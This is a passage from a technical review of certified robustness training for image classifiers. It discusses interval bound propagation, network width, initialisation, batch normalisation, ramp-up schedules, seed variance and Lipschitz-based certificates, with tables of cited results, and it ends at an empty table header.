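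When T has entries of both signs, IBP's bounds can grow exponentially even though the true state stays bounded. Xie and Alanwar take T to be 0.6 times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. If the input can vary by ε at every step, the true state never moves further than 4.7ε from zero, but IBP's radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), or about 23,000ε after 50 steps. Xie and Alanwar also construct an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, in which the effect of a perturbation on the true state fades, but the width of IBP's box settles at 0.94 or more, however small the perturbation.

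These results fit the path argument, in which additional layers loosen the bounds only when they mix effects of opposite sign. An image classifier probably cannot avoid this mixing entirely, because it has to compare neighbouring pixels.

Tight bounds over time do not guarantee high clean accuracy either. Xie and Alanwar trained small models on one task, using a loss based on bounds that hold however many times a perturbed passage is repeated. Although minGRU-type models and Mamba both have tight bounds over time, the minGRU-type models kept over 80% clean accuracy with every random seed, while Mamba fell below 78% with two of three seeds.

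### How much accuracy width adds

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with plain IBP at 2/255, at widths from half to 16 times the usual. Each increase in width raised the share of training images that IBP certified, but by less each time, and tightness slowly fell.

The next table shows what width did for accuracy on test images.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Increase in width | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
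|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 4× | 98.83 → 98.86 | 98.10 → 98.23 |
| | SABR | 4× | 98.99 → 98.99 | 98.20 → 98.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 4× | 97.44 → 97.66 | 93.26 → 93.35 |
| | SABR | 4× | 98.82 → 98.48 | 93.38 → 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 2× | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 |
| | SABR | 2× | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
| | IBP-R | 2× | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 2× | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 |
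| | SABR | 2× | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 2× | 25.33 → 25.40 | 19.46 → 19.92 |
| | SABR | 2× | 28.63 → 28.97 | 21.21 → 21.36 |

Mao and colleagues say that width improves certified accuracy in every setting, but certified accuracy fell slightly in wider networks trained with plain IBP at 8/255. Many of the changes are also smaller than the half point that Kaulen and colleagues treat as noise.

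Doubling the network's width at 2/255 adds only 0.13 points of clean accuracy under plain IBP, 0.65 under SABR and 2.03 under IBP-R, which relies on interval bounds far less than IBP does. On the smaller network discussed earlier, tightness ran in the opposite order, highest for IBP and lowest for IBP-R. The methods that constrain the weights least therefore seem to benefit most from extra neurons, which is what we would expect if IBP's constraint matters more than the number of weights. But three differences are weak evidence, and part of IBP-R's gain may reflect a weak baseline. When De Palma retrained IBP-R at the standard width, clean accuracy averaged 79.55%, 1.1 points above the baseline used in this comparison.

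Better training has helped more than extra width. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues' tuned SABR network has standard width but beats the double-width one by 2.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, doubling the width adds 0.5 points under IBP and 0.8 under SABR, while the best certified networks are still about 23.5 points below PGD training. These results give little evidence that a much larger network would close that gap, though it remains possible.

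Width matters far more in very narrow networks. Mao and colleagues trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.1. Widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised clean accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31% and certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tightness fell from 0.87 to 0.80. All of these layers are narrower than the 784-pixel input, so the reconstruction theorem may be relevant, although the wider network also has more weights. In adversarial training, by contrast, width improves clean accuracy but can make predictions less stable under perturbation, according to a finding by Wu and colleagues that Mao and colleagues cite.

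### Other activation functions

With ReLU, only a dead neuron passes on an interval of width zero, and its output is always 0. An alternative is the ramp function, which is flat, then rises, then is flat again. A neuron on the upper flat part also passes on an interval of width zero, but its output is not 0, so later layers receive a different value than they would from a neuron that is off.

Lyu and colleagues proposed a ramp with adjustable parameters, called ParamRamp. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, list ParamRamp's published results beside those of ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP had 45.98% clean and 33.06% certified accuracy with ReLU, and 48.06% and 34.92% with ParamRamp. Part of the gain in certified accuracy may come from Lyu and colleagues' tighter verifier, but the verifier does not affect clean accuracy. On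 MNIST at 0.4, switching from ReLU to ParamRamp lowered clean accuracy from 97.83% to 97.64%.

ReLU networks have since caught up. Shi and colleagues trained a CNN7 with batch normalisation in every layer, new initial weights and extra regularisation. It averaged 48.28% clean and 34.42% certified accuracy after 160 passes over the data, compared with 3,200 passes for ParamRamp. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned CROWN-IBP with ReLU to reach 52.47% clean and 34.41% certified accuracy. Better training of the ReLU network might therefore have produced the same 2.1-point gain as ParamRamp. A fair test would give both activations the same modern set-up and search budget.

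De Palma reports that the teacher-based method CC-Dist also works with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends. Learning from a teacher therefore does not depend on ReLU, but the result does not show that tanh reduces the loss of clean accuracy.

### Residual networks

A residual network adds a block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Shi and colleagues compared CNN7 with two residual networks, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, using their improved IBP training. The table shows clean accuracy, with IBP-certified accuracy in brackets.

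| Dataset and radius | CNN7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 97.67 (88.97) | 97.23 (88.24) | 96.78 (86.57) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.28 (34.42) | 48.05 (34.09) | 46.32 (33.09) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.71 (17.64) | 25.41 (17.25) | 21.09 (14.22) |

ResNeXt is clearly worse than CNN7. On CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet's clean accuracy is only 0.23 points below CNN7's, which is within the variation between runs, but Wide-ResNet takes about twice as long to train for no gain. Under adversarial training at 8/255, networks of other designs reach higher clean accuracy than CNN7, though they may also have been trained differently. Certified training has shown no comparable benefit from a change of architecture.

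Residual networks may be at a disadvantage because each block adds its input to its output. Shi and colleagues scale the initial weights so that each layer leaves the average interval width unchanged, and the addition then doubles it. But they note that halving the weights after each addition removes this doubling, and Wide-ResNet has only three blocks, so even without the correction the width would grow by a factor of eight at most.

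The compared networks also have far too few blocks to show whether residual connections would make depth useful. A residual block copies its input when its weights are zero, and IBP is exact for such a copy. In principle, this should help with the problem that seems to hold back networks of more than seven layers.

De Palma also found CC-Dist effective on PreActResNet18, a deeper residual network. This shows that a teacher also helps with another architecture, but not that PreActResNet18 outperforms CNN7.

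### Whether CNN7 leads because researchers tuned for it

Shi and colleagues developed their method largely on CNN7. They used it to test each component and to check the weight of their regulariser, then kept the same weight for the other networks. They also made Wide-ResNet more like CNN7 by removing its average pooling, because the pooling lowered accuracy under every training method they tried.

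The regulariser does not explain CNN7's lead on CIFAR-10. The networks ranked in the same order under plain IBP with only full batch normalisation kept from Shi and colleagues' additions. Clean accuracy was 46.20% for CNN7, 45.69% for Wide-ResNet and 44.77% for ResNeXt. The learning rate and schedule could still favour CNN7. Later tuning raised CNN7's clean accuracy under plain IBP by 2.5 points at this radius, far more than its 0.51-point lead over Wide-ResNet.

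Kaulen and colleagues compared plain convolutional networks more fairly by tuning five designs separately on CIFAR-10 at 2/255: CNN7, a version with half its filters, one with twice as many, a five-layer network and a nine-layer network. The wide CNN7 gave very good trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy with every training method. Some of the best networks were standard CNN7s, including more than half of those for SABR. One five-layer network was among the best for MTL-IBP and another for CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues mention no nine-layer network among the best, so tuning on seven-layer networks does not seem to be the only reason extra depth doesn't help.

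They call the experiment preliminary because the verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may favour smaller networks. The published verification times for the standard CNN7 come from runs with 1,000 seconds per image, so including those results would favour it further. Larger networks also take longer to tune. For MTL-IBP, tuning took 237 hours for the standard CNN7, 340 for the nine-layer network and 409 for the wide one.

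The comparison included no residual networks and did not cover 8/255. CNN7's lead over deeper plain networks is therefore reasonably well supported at the small radius, but its tiny lead over Wide-ResNet at 8/255 could easily disappear if each had its own search. To matter for the main question, the improvement from such a search would have to be much larger than that lead, enough to recover a good part of the missing 23.5 points.

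## Initial weights, batch normalisation and warm-up

Certified training can fail to find good weights that exist for a network, so its result may depend on the initial weights. The choice among random initialisations matters little, however. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an initialisation designed for IBP adds less than a point of clean accuracy in a long training run. Batch normalisation in every layer adds about three points, and more than doubling the length of training adds about five.

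### How fast the bounds widen

Shi and colleagues calculate how much IBP's intervals widen from one layer to the next in a network with random weights. They use "tightness" to mean the width of these intervals, not the ratio τ.

Take a neuron with n inputs. In a convolutional layer, n is the area of the filter times the number of incoming channels, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs. IBP multiplies the width of each input interval by the absolute value of its weight and adds up the results. The average width before the ReLU is therefore

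n × E|W| × the average width of the inputs,

where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

The ReLU then halves the average width. With random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, every interval is as likely as its mirror image. The ReLU turns [−2, 4] into [0, 4] and its mirror image [−4, 2] into [0, 2]. The output widths are 4 and 2, so their average is 3, half the original width of 6. The average is also half the original width for an interval wholly above zero, because that interval keeps all its width while its mirror image loses all of it.

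From one layer to the next, the bounds therefore widen by a factor of

(n/2) × E|W|.

Xavier initialisation is a common default. The version that Shi and colleagues use draws each weight uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, so the average absolute weight is 1/(2√n) and the growth factor is √n/4. Kaiming initialisation uses larger weights, which keep the size of ordinary signals steady in a ReLU network. The table gives the growth factors that Shi and colleagues measured for the layer sizes in CNN7, along with those for their own replacement.

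| Inputs per neuron | Xavier | Kaiming | IBP initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.30 | 3.20 | 1.01 |
| 576 | 6.00 | 14.70 | 1.00 |
| 1,152 | 8.48 | 20.77 | 1.00 |
| 32,768 | 45.25 | 110.85 | 1.00 |

After its first layer, CNN7 has two layers with 576 inputs per neuron, two with 1,152 and one with 32,768. With Xavier weights and no batch normalisation, these five layers widen the bounds by a combined factor of about 117,000, because their individual factors multiply.

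The replacement, IBP initialisation, draws weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that makes the growth factor exactly 1. The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π). Setting (n/2) × σ√(2/π) equal to 1 gives

σ = √(2π)/n.

For a neuron with 32,768 inputs, σ is about 0.00008.

### Narrower bounds that are no more exact

IBP initialisation makes the bounds narrower, but it does not make IBP more exact, since rescaling a layer leaves τ unchanged.

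IBP initialisation narrows the bounds only by making the weights smaller. The normal version of Kaiming initialisation gives the weights of a neuron with n inputs a standard deviation of √(2/n). This keeps the signal (the neurons' values on clean images) at a steady size and widens the bounds by a factor of √(n/π) per layer, which is 13.5 for 576 inputs. IBP initialisation uses the same distribution with every weight 13.5 times smaller, so the bounds stay the same width but the signal shrinks by a factor of 13.5. With either method, each layer makes the bounds 13.5 times wider relative to the signal.

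Batch normalisation undoes most of the rescaling. For each neuron, it subtracts the average value over a batch of clean images, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. It does the same to both ends of the neuron's interval. If a layer's weights are 13.5 times smaller, so is the standard deviation, and the division restores both the signal and the interval to the size they would have had without the rescaling. A small constant that prevents division by zero makes the cancellation slightly inexact. In a CNN7 with batch normalisation before every ReLU, the smaller weights can therefore directly narrow the bounds only in the final layer, which has no batch normalisation.

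The initial weights can also change how quickly the network learns. Shi and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the scale of the weights, so small weights change faster relative to their size.

Measurements early in training suggest that the effect is real but short-lived. Shi and colleagues compared the width of the intervals at the last layer with the width at the input, in a CNN7 with full batch normalisation. If the logarithms they report are natural, the intervals in the first epoch were about 12 million times as wide at the last layer with the old initial weights, and about 105,000 times as wide with the new ones. By the fourth epoch, the factors were 147,000 and 76,000. The bounds still exploded with the new weights, which had lost most of their advantage.

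The scale of the initial weights still affects the final result a little. With plain IBP and full batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 32.99% (standard deviation 0.29) from Xavier weights and 31.93% (0.30) from Kaiming weights. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the bounds growing faster with Kaiming weights. But Kaiming's growth factors are about 2.45 times Xavier's in every layer, as if the weights were 2.45 times larger, and batch normalisation should cancel that scaling in the hidden layers. The one-point difference may therefore come from the final layer or from the speed of early learning.

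*CTBENCH* used Kaiming weights for adversarial training and IBP initialisation for certified training, so the starting weights had different scales. Mao and colleagues used batch normalisation before every ReLU in both cases, so this difference is unlikely to explain much of the 24.4-point gap between PGD and MTL-IBP at 8/255.

### Why IBP training switches neurons off

Training can easily narrow IBP's bounds by switching neurons off. Suppose a neuron's input lies in [−1, 3]. The ReLU's output then lies in [0, 3], which has width 3. If training lowers the neuron's bias by 2, the input lies in [−3, 1] and the output in [0, 1], with width 1. If training lowers the bias by another 1, the neuron is dead for this image and its output interval has width zero. Raising the original bias by 2 instead would make the neuron active, with an output in [1, 5] and width 4. The weights are the same in every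 case, so lowering the bias narrows the output interval without making the neuron's input any less sensitive to perturbations.

A dead neuron also receives no gradient from the image. If it is dead for every image, the classification loss cannot revive it. Shi and colleagues argue that too many dead neurons reduce the network's capacity and block gradients.

Linear relaxations are exact for active neurons as well as dead ones, so training with them should favour dead neurons less. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP left about 19% of neurons active without special regularisation. Neither IBP initialisation nor their regularisers significantly changed CROWN-IBP's results.

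Batch normalisation counters the bias towards dead neurons. Its first step, centring, moves each neuron's average input to zero, so a neuron cannot drift below zero for all images just because the layers before it have changed. The learned shift that follows can still push it below zero, but only if training moves the shift that way. The effect of the second step, rescaling, is less obvious. Shi and colleagues conjecture that it makes the network easier to optimise, so that training relies less on switching neurons off to lower the loss.

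The table shows separate tests of the two steps on CNN7 at 8/255. The last row gives results for the complete method, including the regularisers described below. The accuracies are means with standard deviations.

| Batch normalisation | Active neurons (%) | Dead neurons (%) | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 90.6 | 42.64 ± 0.45 | 30.09 ± 0.31 |
| Centring only | 13.5 | 84.7 | 44.64 ± 0.17 | 31.93 ± 0.02 |
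| Rescaling only | 16.9 | 80.4 | 45.59 ± 0.49 | 32.22 ± 0.46 |
| Both | 21.3 | 75.9 | 48.28 ± 0.40 | 34.42 ± 0.30 |

Each step helps on its own, and together they almost triple the share of active neurons. Even so, three quarters of the neurons are still inactive for a typical image.

### Separating the effects

Shi and colleagues also add two regularisers, whose weight falls to zero as the radius grows to its target. The first penalises any layer whose average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. The second penalises a layer if the contributions of its active and dead neurons to the average or the variance of the interval centres differ by more than a factor of two.

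The first regulariser depends on batch normalisation. Without it, training could lower the penalty by making all the network's outputs small, which would shrink the signal along with the bounds.

The next table shows their ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with five runs per setting. The short schedule has 70 epochs, including 20 of ramp-up, and the long one has 160, including 80 of ramp-up. Both begin with one epoch of warm-up at radius zero.

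| Setting | Clean, 70 epochs (%) | Clean, 160 epochs (%) | Certified, 160 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 40.67 ± 0.70 | 42.92 ± 0.29 | 30.57 ± 0.28 |
| In convolutional layers only | 38.05 ± 0.80 | 42.79 ± 0.65 | 30.79 ± 0.30 |
| In every hidden layer (full) | 41.28 ± 0.27 | 46.20 ± 0.71 | 32.99 ± 0.29 |
| Full, IBP initialisation | 41.07 ± 0.29 | 45.41 ± 0.64 | 32.37 ± 0.34 |
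| Full, IBP initialisation, width regulariser | 43.24 ± 0.38 | 46.92 ± 0.26 | 33.26 ± 0.20 |
| Full, IBP initialisation, neuron regulariser | 41.51 ± 0.42 | 46.71 ± 0.76 | 33.54 ± 0.44 |
| Full, both regularisers | 41.21 ± 0.40 | 47.55 ± 0.34 | 33.66 ± 0.38 |
| Full, both regularisers, IBP initialisation | 43.36 ± 0.48 | 48.28 ± 0.40 | 34.42 ± 0.32 |

Full batch normalisation, which includes the hidden linear layer as well as the convolutional layers, has the largest effect of any component. Over 160 epochs it cuts the clean error from 57.08% to 53.80%. Batch normalisation in the convolutional layers alone does not improve clean accuracy, and over 70 epochs it lowers it by 2.6 points. Earlier versions of CNN7 had no batch normalisation in the hidden linear layer.

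IBP initialisation does not help by itself. Over 160 epochs, clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower with it than with Xavier weights, though with five runs each this could be chance. Shi and colleagues suggest that the smaller signal harms early training, when the radius is small and the certified loss is close to the ordinary loss. With both regularisers, IBP initialisation adds 0.7 points, which is probably a real gain because it is about three times the standard error of the difference.

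Over the short schedule, IBP initialisation adds 2.2 points to the network with both regularisers. A longer run therefore seems to recover most of the accuracy lost to worse initialisation. The regularisers still help in the longer run. Without IBP initialisation, they leave clean accuracy unchanged over 70 epochs but add 1.4 points over 160.

The strength of the regularisers matters about as much as the initial weights. Shi and colleagues set the regularisation weight to 0.5 for all the CIFAR-10 results above. Raising it to 1 increased clean accuracy from 48.28% to 49.02%, but raising it to 2 reduced accuracy to 46.20%. In their wider search, Kaulen and colleagues varied this weight between 0 and 1. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP gave strictly better trade-offs with a lower weight than earlier work had used, and one of the listed IBP networks did not use the regularisers.

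At other radii, IBP initialisation and the two regularisers together improved the clean accuracy of plain IBP by less. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 66.35% to 66.84% at 2/255 and from 35.48% to 36.65% at 16/255. On MNIST at 0.1, it hardly changed.

### Whether dead neurons cause the loss

In the four networks with different forms of batch normalisation, clean accuracy rises with the share of active neurons. If dead neurons were the main cause of the accuracy loss, better training methods should also leave fewer of them.

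At the small radius of 0.1 on MNIST, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks in *CTBENCH* have fewer neurons on for the unperturbed image than the IBP network, yet both are more accurate. These two methods keep more neurons on at radius 0.3 than at 0.1, while plain IBP does not. Mao and colleagues therefore suggest that what matters is the ability to keep as many on as the task requires.

Ordinary training also leaves many neurons inactive, with only 43% on for a clean MNIST image. A neuron that is off for some images can still help to tell them apart from others, and is useless only if it is off for every image. The percentages above do not separate these two cases, so they do not measure how much capacity a network has lost. Counting the neurons that are off for every training image would be more informative.

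Batch normalisation may also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to dead neurons, since it helps ordinary training too. A direct test would change only the number of dead neurons, and the neuron regulariser comes closest to this. Added to full batch normalisation and IBP initialisation, it raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points over 160 epochs. This suggests that dead neurons do some harm at 8/255, but 1.3 points is a small part of the accuracy that certified training loses there.

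### Warm-up and ramp-up as a search for a start

Shi and colleagues point out that the epochs before the radius reaches its target can be seen as a search for better initial weights. At first the radius is close to zero, so the network mainly learns to classify. Each small increase in the radius then starts from weights trained for a slightly smaller one, so the final phase begins with trained weights rather than random ones.

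Warm-up was once very long. One CROWN-IBP set-up from 2020 spent 900 of its 2,000 epochs on it, and Shi and colleagues estimate that the set-up took about 58 GPU-hours. Their 160-epoch schedule took 2.6 hours and raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and certified accuracy by 1.0 point. The schedule increases the radius exponentially for the first quarter of ramp-up and linearly after that, so the radius stays small for longer.

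Training for 160 epochs instead of 70 raised clean accuracy by 4.9 points, both for plain IBP with full batch normalisation and for the complete method. Some of this gain comes from the final phase, which grew from 49 epochs to 79.

Results on TinyImageNet isolate the effect of ramp-up better, because total training stayed at 80 epochs. Lengthening ramp-up from 10 epochs to 20 raised the clean accuracy of plain IBP from 24.50% to 25.32%, and that of the complete method from 24.80% to 25.71%. Certified accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Shi and colleagues found more dead neurons on CIFAR-10 with a shorter schedule, which may explain part of the benefit.

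Kaulen and colleagues chose the lengths of both phases by search, allowing up to five epochs for warm-up and up to three quarters of the total for ramp-up. The table gives the range of ramp-up lengths among the networks they list.

| Dataset and radius | Total epochs | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 160 | 67–89 | 54–74 | 104–108 | 74–83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 260 | 129–163 | 111–162 | 102–147 | 111–160 |
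| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 160 | 51–80 | 59–65 | 25–44 | 86–87 |

For comparison, Mao and colleagues used 120 epochs of ramp-up at 8/255, out of 240. No listed network uses the longest ramp-up in the search range, so an even longer one does not seem worth the epochs it takes from the final phase, though it might be if the total were larger.

The best length for warm-up and ramp-up depends on the method and the dataset. Kaulen and colleagues report that SABR gained from a longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10 but from a shorter one on TinyImageNet. For plain IBP, a longer warm-up and ramp-up may help in the same way as a heavier weight on the clean loss, by giving the network more time to become accurate before the interval bounds dominate.

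The chosen warm-up length was more often at the limit of the search range. Earlier work had used at most one epoch at radius zero, but the listed MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 used four or five, and Kaulen and colleagues attribute their better trade-offs partly to the longer warm-up. Two MTL-IBP networks for TinyImageNet also used five, so more than five might work even better. The pattern is less clear at 8/255, where the listed networks used anywhere from zero to five epochs.

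These searches started every network from IBP initialisation and changed many settings at once. They show which schedules accompany good results, but not how much accuracy each extra epoch of warm-up adds.

### How much the random seed matters

The random seed sets the initial weights and usually also the order of the training images. With ordinary training, the seed can determine whether a verifier can prove anything. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran a leading complete verifier on 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image.

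| Radius | Mean share certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The clean accuracies of the same ten networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The choice of test images does not explain the spread in certified accuracy. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the networks' scores on the halves correlated at 0.966 or higher.

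The spread looks less extreme when expressed as a difference in radius. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share certified falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the networks' provable radius, or a seventh of the radius tested. Le and Cao chose radii at which the average network goes from mostly certifiable to mostly not, where small differences in provable radius have the largest effect on the share certified.

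On a second task, finding frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with the gains in eleven papers on certified robustness, including those that introduced CROWN-IBP and SABR. They find the gains unconvincing because nearly all are smaller than the spread. But they assume that certified training varies as much as ordinary training, when it varies less.

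| Training | Dataset and radius | Runs | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | MNIST, 0.1 | 3 | 98.86 ± 0.06 | 98.25 ± 0.03 |
| SABR | MNIST, 0.1 | 3 | 99.15 ± 0.08 | 98.42 ± 0.03 |
| STAPS | MNIST, 0.1 | 3 | 99.15 ± 0.04 | 98.38 ± 0.10 |
| IBP, complete method of Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5 | 48.28 ± 0.40 | 34.42 ± 0.32 |

The MNIST figures come from Mao and colleagues, who used a radius 14 times as large as the one at which ordinary networks varied by 28.9 points. Kaulen and colleagues likewise found standard deviations of at most half a point over three seeds. Certified training probably varies so little because it optimises the provable bounds directly. Without that, two networks that classify equally well can differ greatly in how hard they are to certify.

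Half a point can still distort comparisons between similar methods. For IBP at 8/255, *CTBENCH* lists 48.94% as the earlier published clean accuracy. This matches the best of five runs by Shi and colleagues, whose average was 0.7 points lower. A method that beats that average by 0.7 points might only have had a lucky seed. But certified training loses 37 points of clean accuracy at 8/255, which is far too much for luck to explain.

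### Starts that are not random

The small spread across seeds shows that the particular random weights drawn from a given distribution hardly matter. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of initialisation, such as starting from the weights of a network that is already accurate.

In Balauca and colleagues' smoothed CROWN experiments at 8/255, starting from IBP-trained weights gave better accuracy than starting from random ones, which suggests that initial weights can matter. The pretrained network also had more training in total, which may account for some of the gain, and it still did no better than MTL-IBP.

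A more informative experiment would start certified training at 8/255 from an adversarially trained CNN7, which has about 78% clean accuracy, and compare it with a random start given the same total number of epochs. If both ended near 55% clean accuracy with the same certified accuracy, that would rule out the initial weights as a major cause of the lost clean accuracy, at least for that training method. If the pretrained network stayed well above 55%, there must be better weights that the usual ramp-up doesn't reach, and CNN7 would have unused capacity at this radius, as it does at 2/255.

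In such a test, starting the ramp-up at the full radius could destroy the accurate weights in the first few steps, because the very wide bounds of an adversarially trained network could produce a huge loss. If the ramp-up were too gradual, the randomly initialised network would also have time to become accurate, and the two runs would differ little by the time the bounds began to affect the loss. Training from both starts with several ramp-up lengths would separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the schedule.

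Depth could be tested in a similar way. A nine-layer network can reproduce a seven-layer one exactly, so it could start as a copy of a trained CNN7. Training it further would then show whether the extra layers are useless for certified training or only hard to train from random weights.

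## Whether other kinds of certificate also cost accuracy

Networks certified without interval bounds also lose clean accuracy, so IBP cannot be the only cause. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network built for a different kind of certificate has almost the same clean accuracy as MTL-IBP. Less accuracy is lost at small perturbations, where a very large network trained on extra generated images now combines 92.7% clean accuracy with useful guarantees.

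### A certificate from the margin

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance ε never moves its output by more than Lε. The margin of a classifier is the gap between its highest logit and the next. Under per-pixel perturbations (the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any coordinate), each logit moves by at most Lε. The highest can fall by Lε while another rises by Lε, so the prediction is safe if

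ε < margin / (2L).

For Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm), L limits the combined movement of all the logits, and the 2 becomes √2.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives such a constant for ReLU networks under the ℓ2 norm. A weight matrix stretches distances by at most a factor called its operator norm, and a ReLU never increases a distance. The product of the hidden layers' norms therefore bounds how far the last hidden layer's output can move per unit of change in the input. That product times the length of the difference between two rows of the final matrix bounds how fast the gap between the two corresponding class scores can change.

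This product can be far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the product is never tighter than IBP for linear layers. Each layer's operator norm is then its largest row sum of absolute weights, so effects of opposite sign cannot cancel.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the product of the layers' norms can be exact even when signs are mixed. An example is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. It is orthogonal, so it preserves Euclidean distances, and applying it twice returns the original input. The product of the norms is correctly 1 × 1 = 1, whereas IBP gives a radius of 2ε for the same two layers, twice the true one. The matrix computes the scaled sum and difference of two pixels, a pattern for which interval bounds cannot be exact when no weight is zero.

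### What the constraint allows

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that limiting the Lipschitz constant need not reduce accuracy. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing its logits by L gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions. The constraint limits how steeply the outputs change but not the shape of the decision boundary.

They also prove that a 1-Lipschitz network can classify two separated classes without error. The ideal function is the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by ε changes this distance by at most ε, and the resulting certificate is exact. As with the nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues, the existence of such a network is little evidence that a trained one will classify new images accurately. Béthune and colleagues trained a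 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 even with random labels.

In their account, the usual loss function is partly to blame for the poor accuracy of Lipschitz networks. Ordinary networks can drive cross-entropy towards zero by making their logits larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the loss with a temperature T is

ln(1 + exp(−T × label × output)).

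If the outputs are about 0.1 in size, the default T = 1 gives a loss of 0.64 for a correct answer and 0.74 for a wrong one, so correcting a mistake reduces the loss only slightly. Training mostly raises the average signed margin, even if some images end up misclassified. Béthune and colleagues prove that maximising this average can give an error arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes do not overlap. With T = 100, the same outputs give a loss of almost zero for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one.

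With a well-chosen loss, their small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. But when they varied the temperature or the required margin, robust accuracy fell as clean accuracy rose. The loss sets the balance between the two, much as κ does in IBP training, but does not remove the trade-off. At higher temperatures, it also took more training images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy.

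### Per-pixel perturbations need unusual neurons

Rescaling preserves accuracy, but it shrinks the margin along with the Lipschitz constant, so it does not improve the certificate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove that standard designs can give very poor certificates under the ℓ∞ norm. In these designs, the absolute values of the weights in each row of a layer sum to at most 1, and the activation function has a slope between −1 and 1.

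Suppose a network must detect whether any of d pixels is on, where each pixel is either 0 or 1. Two different inputs differ by 1 in some pixel, so a robust classifier could tolerate any perturbation below 1/2. A linear neuron has to divide a total weight of 1 among the d pixels, so one lit pixel raises its output by only 1/d, which gives a certified radius of 1/(2d). Zhang and colleagues prove that extra layers and other activation functions cannot increase this radius. For 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, it is 0.00016, far below 8/255, which is 0.031. Classifying photographs may not resemble this task, but the theorem covers functions as basic as AND and OR.

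One way around the limit is to let neurons sort their inputs. MaxMin networks sort them in pairs, but with 784 inputs they need more than ten layers to approximate a maximum closely. The published ones had at most four. This limited expressiveness does not always reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST, one MaxMin network had 97.0% clean accuracy but only 2.0% certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.3.

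Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual neuron with one that computes

the largest value of |xᵢ − wᵢ|, plus a bias.

If no input changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most ε, at any network depth. One forward pass gives the margin, and half the margin is the certified radius. Each neuron can also compute a maximum exactly if every wᵢ is the same large negative number and the bias subtracts the resulting offset.

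These networks are hard to train because only the input with the largest difference receives a gradient. When Zhang and colleagues trained them directly, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch. They therefore began with a smoother distance that depends on all the inputs and gradually turned it into the maximum.

Their network reached 56.80% clean and 33.30% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Shi and colleagues list another 2021 result for this type of network, with 51.68% clean and 35.10% certified accuracy. A variant with two ordinary layers on top reached 35.42% certified accuracy, but it was trained with an IBP loss, so it doesn't test what happens without interval bounds.

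In the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues extended the design to SortNet, whose neurons sort all their inputs and then take a weighted sum. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy in brackets, and repeats MTL-IBP's figures from *CTBENCH*.

| Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
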